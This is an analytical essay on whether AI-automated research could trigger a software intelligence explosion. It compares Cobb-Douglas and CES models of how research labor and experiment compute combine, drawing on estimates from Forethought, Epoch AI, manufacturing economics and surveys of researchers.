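Forethought would put r near the top of the adjusted range if improvements in prompting and in the software around a model can produce a lot of progress, since this research needs little computing power. It would put r lower if progress requires large experiments. Counting only researchers is closest to right in the first case, and counting only compute is closest in the second. The appendix by Whitfill and colleagues doesn't help to choose between these cases, because it considers only the historical growth of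 human staff. In its formula, labor's contribution is proportional to labor's growth in log points. A hundredfold rise in labor over a year is 4.6 log points, about ten times the growth that they found too small to matter much.

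## Fixed Cobb-Douglas weights

Cobb-Douglas splits the weight between research labor and compute in fixed proportions. Labor's weight can range from zero, which counts only compute, to one, which counts only researchers.

### The appeal of constant weights

The formula needs only one parameter, compute's weight γ. A CES formula also needs a value for ρ. Epoch AI researchers, quoted by Forethought, write that they know of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. Constant weights also make the index easy to update, because a modeler needs only the year's growth in compute and labor.

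Under Cobb-Douglas, adding labor alone can raise R without limit. Ho and Whitfill use it as a baseline because scarce compute reduces the gains from adding only labor but never eliminates them. If compute has two thirds of the weight, each doubling of labor on the same chips raises R by 26%, no matter how many doublings came before.

Cobb-Douglas isn't necessarily a good compromise for a modeler who doesn't know whether labor and compute are complements or substitutes. Whitfill and Wu call σ = 1 the intermediate case, but its result can be far from the average over the values the modeler considers plausible. Suppose the modeler thinks σ is equally likely to be 0.71 or 2.58. With equal starting weights, a hundredfold rise in labor multiplies R by 3.9 in the first case and 35 in the second, for an average of about 19, compared with 10 under Cobb-Douglas.

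The weights also correspond roughly to how a laboratory divides its spending between labor and compute, because a cost-minimizing laboratory in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to its weight.

### Two thirds on compute

Ho and Whitfill base their compute weight on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which they put at $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That makes compute's share 59%. When they count only research staff, but include equity pay and a broader set of research spending, the share rises to about 75%. They use the average of the two shares, 67%.

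They then estimate how fast each input has grown since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew by about 1.3 log points a year (3.7-fold), and its staff by about 0.85 (2.3-fold). Research input therefore grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 log points a year

which is slightly more than a tripling. Over the same period, they estimate, the training efficiency of language models grew by about 1.1 log points a year. If growth has been steady, the return to all research input, λ/(1 − φ), is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Doubling both researchers and chips would almost double efficiency.

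With the chips fixed, only labor's third of the weight counts toward the feedback loop, so the relevant return is about 0.33 × 0.96, or 0.32. Progress accelerates only if this return is above 1. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to their other estimates, which use the number of published papers to measure research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates for these fields were all above 1 before the correction and are all below 1 after being divided by three.

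The estimate of 0.32 would stay below 1 even if the growth figures were far off. With the same weights, it would reach 1 only if algorithmic efficiency grew about 30-fold a year instead of threefold, or if research input grew by 0.37 log points a year instead of 1.15. Ho and Whitfill think their figure for input growth may be too high, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute probably grow more slowly. But correcting for this would have to remove two thirds of the measured growth to bring the estimate up to 1.

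The assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research labor is weaker. Ho and Whitfill point out that it holds exactly for inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Their 1.1 measures training efficiency, and a laboratory can also use better training to make each AI researcher more capable. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using 2 would raise the 0.32 to 0.64, which is still too low for progress to accelerate.

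### Equal weights

Davidson and Houlden assume equal weights for labor and compute, and cite no measurement to support them. They start with an AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Labor rises 900-fold and experiment compute stays the same.

They treat the extra copies and the extra speed differently, applying a λ of 0.6 to the number of copies but not to speed. The result is

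30^(0.5 × 0.6) × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

and software improves about 15 times as fast as before. If λ applied to all of R, as it does in the standard law of motion, the answer would be 900^0.3, or about 7.7. Keeping their treatment of speed but moving two thirds of the weight to compute would give about 6. So either change cuts the estimate by half or more, and the authors say they know of no good evidence on λ.

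The Cobb-Douglas figure is one of several that Davidson and Houlden collect. In a survey of five AI researchers, direct answers about the overall speed-up imply a factor of 10 for software, and answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, imply 28. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, derives a factor of 21 from researchers' answers about how much they would slow down with less compute. Its analysis of specific sources of speed-up gives 5 for an AI that may be about as capable as the one Davidson and Houlden have in mind, and 417 for a more capable one.

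Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. The median is lower than most of these estimates because they want to be conservative, and because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements already. In their simulations, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. They estimate a roughly 60% chance of more than three years of overall AI progress within one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten.

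The agreement between their formula and the surveys is mildly reassuring, but the surveys are tiny, and the respondents were guessing about a situation none of them had been in.

### Weights from researchers' guesses

A more familiar question is how much slower research would go with a tenth of the compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, with the same staff, progress falls to 0.1^(γ × λ) of its former rate, so the answer gives an estimate of γ × λ. The researchers interviewed for AI 2027 expected progress to be 40% slower. If λ is 1, that implies a compute weight γ of only 0.22.

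An informal estimate that AI forecasters have debated online is based on a different guess, that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly after adapting, which implies a weight of 0.4. The two guesses are easy to confuse because working 2.5 times more slowly means working at 40% of the old speed, not 40% more slowly. If λ is 0.6, the same slowdown implies a compute weight of 0.66, almost exactly Ho and Whitfill's figure. Some of the apparent disagreement about compute may therefore reflect different views on how much parallel researchers duplicate each other's work.

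In the informal estimate, the forecaster assumed that each year hardware grew 4-fold, research staff 1.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3.5-fold. He or she first divided the yearly multiple for efficiency by the yearly multiple for research input, and the result favored an explosion. Dividing multiples is an easy mistake to make with these formulas, and the ratio changes if growth is measured monthly instead of yearly. A critic redid the calculation with growth rates and got a return of 1.5 to all research input, or 0.9 with compute fixed, just short of the threshold. The forecaster accepted the correction, but then argued that an algorithmic doubling should count as two doublings of labor, which raised the 0.9 to 1.8.

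The table puts these weights, and the extremes of labor alone and Ho and Whitfill's upper estimate, through the same calculation.

Returns to research for different compute weights, by arithmetic from Ho and Whitfill's growth figures:

| Compute's weight | Where the weight comes from | Growth of R (log points a year) | Return to all research input | Return with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
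| 0 | Labor alone | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.22 | Guess of 40% slower progress, λ = 1 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | Guess of 2.5 times slower work, λ = 1 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | Assumed by Davidson and Houlden | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.67 | OpenAI's budget, average | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | OpenAI's budget, upper estimate | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The return to all research input hardly depends on the weight, because the two inputs grew at fairly similar rates. The return with compute fixed depends on it heavily, and exceeds 1 only if compute's weight is below about 0.16, which is lower than any estimate above. If each algorithmic doubling is worth two doublings of labor, the last column doubles and the break-even weight rises to about 0.51. Whether progress accelerates then depends on whether compute's weight is slightly above or below half, and nobody can measure the weight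 that precisely.

Davidson and Houlden's own median for the return with compute fixed is 1.2, close to the 1.02 that the table gives for equal weights after doubling. They derive it differently, starting with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which counts only researchers. They double this because better training makes AI more capable, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after initial training, such as better prompting. They then reduce it to 3 because experiment compute will stop growing, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware will stop growing, and to 1.2 because the difficulty of finding ideas will probably rise faster as software approaches its limits.

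The reduction from 4 to 3 is smaller than equal weights might suggest. If experiments had grown as fast as staff, the Cobb-Douglas formula would halve the estimate. If they had not grown at all, the estimate based on researchers alone would need no cut. Davidson and Houlden choose a reduction between these two because they think the most important experiments are about as large as a leading training run, and the number of experiments that size has not increased. They give a wide range for the return, from 0.4 to 3.6.

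### Constant weights on tasks

Economists also use Cobb-Douglas to combine the tasks that make up production or research. The constant weights then apply to tasks done by AI and tasks done by people, and experiment compute may not appear. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy this way. In its model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

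Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain the results in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automation by AI of 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, and 8% is enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, because hardware research has historically had much milder diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Growth only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to become dramatic.

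The 13% seems surprisingly low, and constant weights are part of the reason. If AI does 13% of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI workers raises the combined output of all tasks by 82%, since 100^0.13 is 1.82. Each further hundredfold increase raises it by another 82%, even though people still do 87% of the tasks no faster than before. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the formula rules out bottlenecks from work that only people can do.

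They therefore consider an alternative in which AI workers get less weight as they become more abundant, which happens when tasks are complements. They call this "endogenous dampening". At Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI workers on 13% of the tasks would raise total labor by only 43%.

Explosive growth remains possible under dampening, but only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to make up for the weight it loses as it becomes abundant. The 13% threshold does not apply here, because when tasks are complements, growth cannot keep accelerating if the share of automated tasks stays fixed below 100%. The six-year figure does not apply either, because the simulation behind it leaves out these bottlenecks.

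Another recent model, by the economists Jones and Tonetti, leads to a more cautious conclusion. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), their model also lets AI automate both production and research, but tasks are complements, and human labor, which improves slowly, holds back growth. Davidson and colleagues cite this work and agree that such bottlenecks are important. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how quickly the number of human-only tasks will shrink, which cannot be resolved by choosing one formula over the other.

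Even rapid automation may not be enough, since Tadepalli's model also requires AI to become more efficient. He compares these gains to population growth in the older economic models. Without efficiency gains, a fixed supply of chips runs a fixed population of AI researchers, which cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

### A laboratory with almost no chips

Cobb-Douglas with fixed weights implausibly implies that a laboratory that loses nearly all of its experiment chips can always make up for the loss with more labor. If it keeps 1% of them and compute has two thirds of the weight, it needs 10,000 times the labor to do as much research as before. With equal weights it needs 100 times the labor, and with a compute weight of 0.4 only about 22 times. Taken literally, the formula implies that enough AI researchers could match today's progress with a single chip. But testing a new training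 method requires training a model, which would take far too long on one chip.

Defenders of Cobb-Douglas can reply that they mean it as a local approximation. Cobb-Douglas and the alternative formulas barely differ when the mix of inputs changes little, so the weights can be right for today's labs even if they are wrong for one with a single chip.

This is a good defense of Ho and Whitfill's estimate of past growth. In their data, compute grew faster than staff by 0.45 log points a year, so compute per researcher roughly quadrupled in three years. If the true formula had ρ = −0.4 and compute started with a weight of 0.67, the weight would have fallen to about 0.54 over that period. Research input would then be growing by 1.09 log points a year, about 5% less than the 1.15 implied by a fixed weight.

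The conclusion about an explosion is also fairly safe if labor and compute are complements, because labor's weight would fall as AI multiplied it, pushing the return with compute fixed further below 0.32. If the inputs are substitutes, assuming a constant weight could reverse the answer, because labor's weight would instead rise toward one and the return toward 0.96, or toward about 1.9 if each algorithmic doubling counts as two doublings of labor.

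The local defense works less well for Davidson and Houlden, whose calculation starts with a 900-fold rise in labor. With equal weights, this raises R 30-fold under Cobb-Douglas, about 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and less than 5-fold at ρ = −0.4. With all of their simulation's parameters at their medians, their equations imply that software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which brings research labor to about 60 billion times its human level on the same chips. With equal weights, R then rises about 250,000-fold under Cobb-Douglas, but at ρ = −0.2 it could never rise more than 32-fold.

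Davidson and Houlden flag σ = 1 as an important assumption. In their simulation, the return to research falls steadily as software approaches its physical limits, and in the median case progress starts to slow after about eight doublings. They set the rate of this decline by estimating how much more efficient learning could become, for example by comparing AI training with human learning. But a shortage of experiments could begin to slow progress much earlier, when software is still far from those limits.

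## The case that compute limits research strongly

The value of σ determines how soon a shortage of experiments would slow research. Some researchers expect it to be well below 1, partly because of how AI research works and partly because economists have found low values in other industries.

### Why thinking can't replace results

Suppose a researcher suspects that her training text contains too many near-duplicate pages. With a hundred times the labor, her lab could write hundreds of filters in an afternoon. But machine learning has no theory good enough to predict which filter will help, so the lab would still have to train small models to find out, and it could train no more of them than before on the same chips.

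Better thinking can get more out of the same chips, but only up to a limit. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and 20 of them lead to improvements worth keeping. With the same chips, unlimited labor could at most find 100 experiments a month that all succeed, which would make research five times as fast. Researchers could raise this limit by making experiments smaller or stopping failures early, but those savings run out too. In the skeptics' view, as Forethought describes it, progress would then slow as ideas get harder to find.

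Some historical evidence supports this view. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, whose work appears in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. It found that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate them. If future advances are similar, a laboratory can't overcome a compute shortage by doing all of its research on tiny models.

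Other evidence shows that compute matters, but not that σ is low. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* states that AI laboratories are constrained by computing power for experiments and not by researchers. Even if this is right, it is mainly evidence about compute's current weight. If compute had 90% of the weight, a laboratory would rather have more chips than more staff even under Cobb-Douglas, which has no ceiling. We therefore can't infer from today's shortages whether labor's weight would fall as labor became abundant.

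Researchers at Epoch AI mention a similar clue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Among various kinds of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. The researchers take this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledge that it doesn't show how strongly experiments and labor complement each other.

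They also point out that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had already automated much research work without dramatically accelerating research. They concede that this isn't direct evidence about experiments, but it suggests that research tasks are complements. The observation dates from early 2025 and is somewhat weaker evidence now that AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research.

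### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's researchers earlier estimated that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if labor were the only input to research. They now consider it unlikely by default, because they think research also needs experimental data. They had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy, where complementarity is common.

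The manufacturing figure of 0.7 comes from a 2014 working paper that became Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021). Epoch AI's researchers write that at this value, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

Forethought reconstructs the argument by rounding ρ to −0.4, which gives the ceiling of 5.7, or roughly sixfold, if labor and compute have equal weights. Without the rounding, a σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of −0.43 and a ceiling of 5.0. If compute starts with two thirds of the weight, the ceiling falls to 2.6.

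A ceiling on the speed of research isn't the same as a limit on the total improvement, and Forethought was unsure how Epoch AI had arrived at "less than an order of magnitude". The law of motion suggests one possible route. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ × A^(φ−1). Suppose unlimited labor raises R fivefold overnight while the chips stay the same. The growth rate jumps by a factor of 5^λ, then declines as A rises and ideas get harder to find. It is back at its old level once A has grown by a factor of

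5^(λ/(1−φ))

The exponent is the return to research. Ho and Whitfill's growth figures imply a return of about 1. With that return, software becomes five times as efficient before progress falls back to its old pace, which fits Epoch AI's claim. With a return of 2, the improvement would be 25-fold. The claim therefore holds only if the return is below about 1.4 and σ is 0.7, and some published estimates of the return are higher than 1.4.

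### What Oberfield and Raval measured

Oberfield and Raval wanted to explain why workers' share of income in American manufacturing had fallen by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. To do so, they needed to know how much more capital manufacturers use per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of capital.

National data can't answer this on their own, because wages and technology change together. If manufacturers buy more machines while wages are rising, the reason could be the higher wages or it could be that the machines have improved. Oberfield and Raval therefore compared plants in different parts of the United States in the same year. They used a census that covers more than 180,000 plants every five years, and assumed that capital costs the same everywhere while wages vary from place to place. For each plant, the relationship is

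ln(capital costs / labor costs) = (σ − 1) × ln(local wage) + other factors

For example, their estimate of σ for 1987 is 0.44, which implies that a plant in an area with 10% higher wages uses about 4% more capital per unit of labor. Its wage bill is still higher relative to its capital costs, so the ratio on the left is about 5% lower. The plant-level estimates for the census years from 1987 to 2007 are roughly between 0.3 and 0.5. Because local wage differences last for decades, these estimates describe how plants adjust in the long run.

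One worry is that wages may be high in some places because plants there use different technology. Oberfield and Raval checked for this by using only wage differences they could trace to outside causes, such as a pleasant climate, which makes people willing to work for less, or growth in local industries other than manufacturing. The estimates hardly changed.

The figure that Epoch AI borrowed is for the whole manufacturing sector, and it is higher because customers respond too. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on workers have to raise their prices more, and they lose business to plants that rely on machines. The sector as a whole then uses more capital per worker even if no single plant changes its methods. In the simplest version of their model,

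σ for the sector = (1 − χ) × σ for a plant + χ × ε

Here ε measures how readily customers switch between plants when prices change, and χ measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital. χ is 0 if all plants use the same mix and 1 if each plant uses only capital or only labor. It averages about 0.1 within industries. To account for the materials that plants buy, the formula uses an adjusted value in place of ε, and this value averages 2.9. With the plant-level σ of 0.44, the formula gives 0.69, close to the average of 0.68 that Oberfield and Raval report for industries in 1987.

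Adding shifts between industries brings the figure for all of manufacturing to 0.72 in 1987 and 0.54 in 2007. Oberfield and Raval summarize their results as 0.5 to 0.7, and when they allow for plants opening and closing, the range averages 0.35 to 0.65. The 0.7 in Epoch AI's argument is therefore at the top of the published range. A lower value would strengthen the argument, since a σ of 0.5 implies a ceiling of 2 with equal weights.

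### Elasticities in published models

Economic models of AI often assume a σ between 0.5 and 0.7. Tadepalli lists three examples. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model uses 0.67, Epoch AI's GATE model uses 0.61 with a range of 0.17 to 0.83, and a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh uses 0.5. All three values are elasticities between tasks, not between labor and experiment compute. According to Tadepalli, the modelers drew them from estimates for capital and labor in the wider economy, the same kind of evidence that Epoch AI used, so they don't independently support the manufacturing figure. He adds that nobody has estimated the elasticity between research tasks.

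GATE shows how different the two kinds of elasticity are. *GATE* (2025) describes an economy in which AI gradually takes over tasks from workers, and the task elasticity determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output. The model has a separate equation for improvements in software:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency and I is total spending on software research. A positive φ in this version means that ideas get harder to find. The model counts a dollar spent on salaries the same as a dollar spent on experiments, so it has no elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute. Its 0.61 figure therefore doesn't measure how much losing chips would slow a laboratory's research.

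The table shows what happens if one nevertheless puts each of these numbers into the CES formula for labor and experiment compute.

Highest possible research input relative to today, with unlimited labor and fixed experiment compute, by arithmetic from each σ:

| Source of σ | Elasticity between | σ | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval, single plants | Capital and labor | 0.3–0.5 | 1.3–2.0 | 1.2–1.5 |
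| Oberfield and Raval, whole sector | Capital and labor | 0.5–0.7 | 2.0–5.0 | 1.5–2.6 |
| Korinek and Suh | Tasks | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| GATE, baseline | Tasks | 0.61 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Davidson (2023) | Tasks | 0.67 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| GATE, upper bound | Tasks | 0.83 | about 30 | about 7 |

The task elasticities imply only a temporary limit. Tadepalli's cap on research labor rises as AI takes over more tasks, and disappears when AI can do all of them. Using GATE's 0.61 as the elasticity between labor and experiment compute would make the limit permanent. With equal weights, research input could then never exceed three times today's level, even with complete automation.

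Numbers also move in the other direction. Tadepalli extends his range for the task elasticity down to 0 partly because one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates for labor and research compute is about zero. He says that such estimates bear on his σ only indirectly, since his compute runs AI workers and theirs trains models and runs experiments. (Their other estimate is well above 1, so the direct evidence is itself divided.)

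### Borrowing a number from another industry

Manufacturing capital consists of buildings and equipment, which may not limit a car worker in the way that a shortage of chips limits an AI researcher. Even for capital and labor, the elasticity of substitution is in dispute. Oberfield and Raval cite estimates of 0.84 for the American economy, 1.25 from a comparison of countries, and 1.3 to 1.6 from Thomas Piketty's work on inequality. If the elasticity is 1 or more, there is no ceiling on how much output can grow by adding labor alone.

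Epoch AI's researchers claim only that estimates from manufacturing should inform a first guess at σ in AI research. They say their evidence is too poor to rule out a σ of 1 or more, but that someone who expects AI research to be unusual should have a reason. This is sensible when there is no good direct estimate. The manufacturing evidence supports some concern about bottlenecks much better than it supports a specific ceiling, because the ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights, raising σ from 0.7 to 0.85 raises the ceiling from 5 to about 50.

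How easily labor can replace compute also depends on the level of aggregation. If a laboratory is like a single plant, σ should be between 0.3 and 0.5, and unlimited labor could at most double research input. But a laboratory runs many projects and can move people and chips between them. A 1955 paper by Hendrik Houthakker showed that a group of plants can behave like a Cobb-Douglas economy even if each plant needs labor and capital in fixed proportions. Similarly, a laboratory may have a lot of room to substitute labor for compute even if each experiment needs a set number of chips. With abundant labor, it could shift toward projects that take a lot of thought and little computing.

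By Oberfield and Raval's formula, if χ were 0.3 instead of 0.1 and everything else stayed the same, σ would be about 1.2 and there would be no ceiling. AI projects plausibly differ more in their need for chips than factories in one industry differ in their need for machines, since some improvements come from better prompts and others from training large models. A defender of the bottleneck view can reply that the projects also have to be good substitutes for each other. If the largest advances need a lot of compute, as the XLab team found that past ones did, many better prompts may not make up for one missing training method, and ε would be much lower than 2.9. Nobody has measured χ or ε for AI research.

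The time horizon also makes the comparison harder. Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants over time and found an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. By this measure, the bottleneck would be most severe just after a sudden jump in labor. Over longer periods, inventors also develop technology that suits the new mix of inputs. Oberfield and Raval show that if σ is below 1 before such inventions, its long-run value lies between its earlier value and 1.

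Forethought argues that AI researchers who think very fast could make this adjustment in days or weeks, so the long-run value would apply almost at once. Proponents of the bottleneck view have a fairly good answer, because a new way of doing research is itself an idea that needs testing, and the tests would use the same scarce chips. They can also answer that the long-run σ in Oberfield and Raval's model is still below 1, but this is less useful, since a value just below 1 barely limits an explosion in practice.

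The sixfold ceiling also depends on σ staying the same while labor grows without limit. Oberfield and Raval don't assume this. Their σ describes how the mix of capital and labor responds to a small change in prices, and they neither assume nor derive a formula for the sector's output. Epoch AI, or Forethought on its behalf, applies their σ to a hundredfold rise in labor. σ might rise as labor grows and laboratories discover methods that need fewer chips. It might also fall, because a laboratory would use the easiest ways of saving compute first, and the ceiling would then be lower than the manufacturing figure suggests.

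Defenders of a low ceiling could also argue directly from what laboratories do instead of from manufacturing. They would have to show that choosing experiments better, running smaller tests and stopping earlier could together make research only a few times faster. Forethought doubts that the ceiling is so low but thinks this argument is viable and worth exploring.

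## The case that compute limits research weakly

Forethought asks how much faster research would go if a laboratory had unlimited labor and the same chips, rather than using an estimate of σ from manufacturing. It finds a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible and thinks the maximum is probably above thirtyfold. If this is right, nearly all economists' estimates of ρ are too low for AI research.

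### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought bases its view on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labor could do. With more labor, a laboratory could choose more promising ideas, design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. It could also make its code more efficient at every level, so that each experiment needs fewer chips. Forethought expects much smaller gains from improving operations at a washing machine factory, which has no clear equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

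These savings multiply. Suppose better choices raise the share of successful experiments from 20% to 60%, and smaller runs and more efficient code cut the compute per experiment to a third. If stopping failing experiments early saves a quarter of the remaining compute, the same chips produce 3 × 3 × 1.33, or 12 times as many improvements. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how several moderate savings could together exceed the sixfold ceiling implied by manufacturing data.

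Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, lists similar gains, including fewer subtle bugs and better allocation of resources. It also notes that some new algorithms work at large scales but not at small ones, which supports the XLab team's doubt about small experiments.

Forethought uses its judgment about the ceiling to choose a range for ρ. With equal weights, a tenfold ceiling corresponds to a ρ of −0.3, and a ceiling of about thirtyfold to −0.2. Forethought assumed Cobb-Douglas in earlier work but now considers that slightly too optimistic, so it settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

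The range for ρ is therefore converted from a guess about the ceiling, and the conversion depends on compute's weight. If compute starts with two thirds of the weight, a tenfold ceiling corresponds to a ρ of −0.18 and a thirtyfold ceiling to −0.12. Somebody who agrees with Forethought about the ceiling but gives compute more weight should put ρ even closer to 0.

Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. It expects compute bottlenecks to matter, but probably late in such an explosion.

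### New methods and better researchers

Forethought also points out that estimates of σ tend to be higher over long periods. To explain this, it cites Charles Jones's 2003 hypothesis that firms eventually find methods that suit the new mix of labor and capital, much as the inventors do in Oberfield and Raval's model.

Suppose each project at a laboratory needs 10 chips and one researcher. With 1,000 chips and 100 researchers, the laboratory can run 100 projects. Hiring another 9,900 researchers does not increase that number, because there are no spare chips. But suppose somebody finds a way to run the same kind of project with 2 chips and 20 researchers, who replace trial runs with careful analysis. The laboratory can now run 500 projects. Switching methods makes the extra researchers useful, even though neither method lets the laboratory substitute labor for chips.

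Forethought describes a thought experiment that it tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Infinitely many AI researchers could do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, and so simulate experiments without using experiment chips. This is impossible in practice, but it shows that a permanent ceiling can't hold exactly as labor grows without limit. It is little evidence about a laboratory with a thousand or a million times today's labor.

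Forethought adds that a laboratory may not need every kind of research to speed up. It might extrapolate from small experiments, improve the software around its models or have AI systems generate training data. If one of these routes needs little compute, the laboratory can concentrate on it. Suppose two routes each supply half of today's progress, and both weight labor and compute equally, but one has ρ = −0.4 and the other is Cobb-Douglas. With 10,000 times the labor and the same compute, the first becomes about 5 times as fast and the second 100 times as fast. Total progress becomes about 53 times as fast, with almost all of the gain from the second route. The argument requires that one route can make up for another, as with the mix of projects discussed earlier.

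The manufacturing estimates also measure only the effect of having more workers, whereas AIs doing research could be smarter and faster as well. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, unlimited labor yields only a 5.7-fold increase. The comparison isn't exact, because today's researchers are not all at the median, but it suggests that a formula that counts only workers leaves out an important factor, their ability.

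Finally, Forethought notes that economists use CES mainly for its convenient theoretical properties. Extrapolating it from small changes in labor to enormous ones is therefore risky, and that risk is an equally good reason to distrust a thirtyfold speed-up and a sixfold ceiling.

### The abacus objection

A more basic objection, raised in an online debate about these estimates, is that the CES formula treats labor and compute symmetrically, so if unlimited labor can raise R only 5.7-fold, the same must be true of unlimited compute.

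With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, increasing compute alone can make research at most 5.7 times as fast. This limit would be absurd if AI companies had their present staff but only one person with an abacus to do the computing, because a modern chip performs about 10^16 times as many operations per second. The critic makes the same point about labor by imagining a world with today's chips and a single slow researcher. Under the same assumptions, adding researchers could make AI progress there at most 5.7 times as fast, yet today's laboratories are surely far more than 5.7 times as productive as that one person.

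Defenders of CES can reply that it would be wrong to use equal weights in both worlds. With only an abacus, another researcher would add almost nothing, so compute would have nearly all the weight. If labor's weight were 0.1%, the ceiling on gains from compute would be 0.001^(−2.5), or about 32 million, even at ρ = −0.4. But today, labs pay very high salaries and researchers ask for more chips, which suggests that both inputs have substantial weight.

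This reply preserves the formula, but it makes the balance between labor and compute depend on the date. The critic estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, while labor has varied by only three or four. If labor and compute are strong complements and have equal weights today, compute must have had nearly all the weight in 2012.

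Weights in 2012 if labor and compute have equal weights today, by arithmetic from the CES formula, with compute per researcher up 4.5 orders of magnitude:

| ρ | Compute's weight in 2012 | Gain in R from doubling labor in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 98% | 1% |
| −0.2 | 89% | 8% |
| −0.1 | 74% | 19% |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 41% |

It is hard to believe that doubling the number of AI researchers in 2012 would have increased research input by only 1%. The critic also considers a later date, when laboratories had a hundredth of today's compute. If the weights were equal then and labor has not changed since, extra labor could now raise R at most about 144-fold under the formula with ρ = −0.4. For the ceiling to be near six today, the weights must have become equal only recently.

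One participant in the debate objected that compute also became far cheaper over this period. Laboratories would therefore have bought more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements, so σ can't be inferred from the growth in compute per researcher alone. This is correct, but it doesn't address the critic's point about 2012, which depends on how useful extra researchers were at the time. The critic also argues that a low σ should have made compute's share of spending fall as chips got cheaper, and sees no sign of this.

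A more promising defense is to count only experiments that are large relative to a frontier training run. The number of these experiments has not grown by anywhere near eight orders of magnitude, so the historical argument becomes much weaker. Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates of σ reflect the same choice, since the high one uses raw compute and the low one uses frontier experiments.

In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant doubts that anyone holds the simple view based on raw compute. They imagine a world where compute grew but nobody was allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet. The extra chips might then have stopped helping because there were too few people to plan so many small experiments. Another participant replies that researchers could have used the chips to search automatically through huge numbers of small designs.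 If so, compute can replace some of the planning, even when experiments stay small.

### A limit set only by compute

The abacus objection is strong against a symmetric CES formula with a low ρ, equal weights today and raw compute as an input. But it doesn't refute a limit that applies only to labor, which the critic considers somewhat plausible. A simple version is

R = K^γ × m(L)

Here m is a labor multiplier that can never exceed, say, ten times its present value. Replacing the abacus with modern chips increases R enormously, because K has no upper limit. Adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips increases R at most tenfold, perhaps because better design can only do so much to increase what researchers learn from an experiment.

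Oddly, this formula implies that if a laboratory keeps increasing labor and compute together, additional labor eventually has almost no value. A defender of the bottleneck view finds this believable, since researchers may learn nothing useful from experiments that are tiny relative to a frontier model, and may run out of ways to improve the design of large experiments.

The critic's best argument against a low cap uses a hypothetical company with OpenAI's chips but much worse staff. Its researchers think at a tenth of the normal speed, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company might well make progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If slower and weaker researchers reduce progress that much, it would be surprising if faster and better ones could barely increase it. A cap near today's level would mean that the benefits of better labor run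 out just above the abilities of current staff.

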